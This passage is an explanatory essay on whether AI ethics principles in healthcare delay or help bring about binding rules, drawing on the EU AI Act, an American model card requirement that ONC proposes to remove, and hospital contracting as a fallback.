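Ethical principles are common, but instructions for carrying them out are scarce, and many hospitals have used models without testing them for bias. Some critics regard the principles as a cover for inaction, because an organisation can easily publish them and then point to them when somebody proposes a law. The evidence fits part of this criticism but doesn't establish the motive. The Dutch researchers mostly wanted fairness but lacked the training to test for it, and most of those who commented on ONC's proposal to remove a binding requirement wanted to keep it. If the principles were mainly a way to avoid rules, more people in the field would probably have welcomed the proposal.

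The opposite view is that principles help bring about rules, and some cases clearly support it. The AI Act's preamble cites the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, and its articles turn "no unfair bias" into a duty to examine particular data sets. The American model card likewise turned transparency into 31 items that a buyer could check. This view explains more of the history, but it can make progress seem more secure than it is, because the European duties have not yet taken effect and the model card will have lasted less than two years.

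The preparation is still useful. A hospital can recover much of what the US government is removing by requiring it in contracts, and this takes fairly little effort because ONC has already listed what to ask for.
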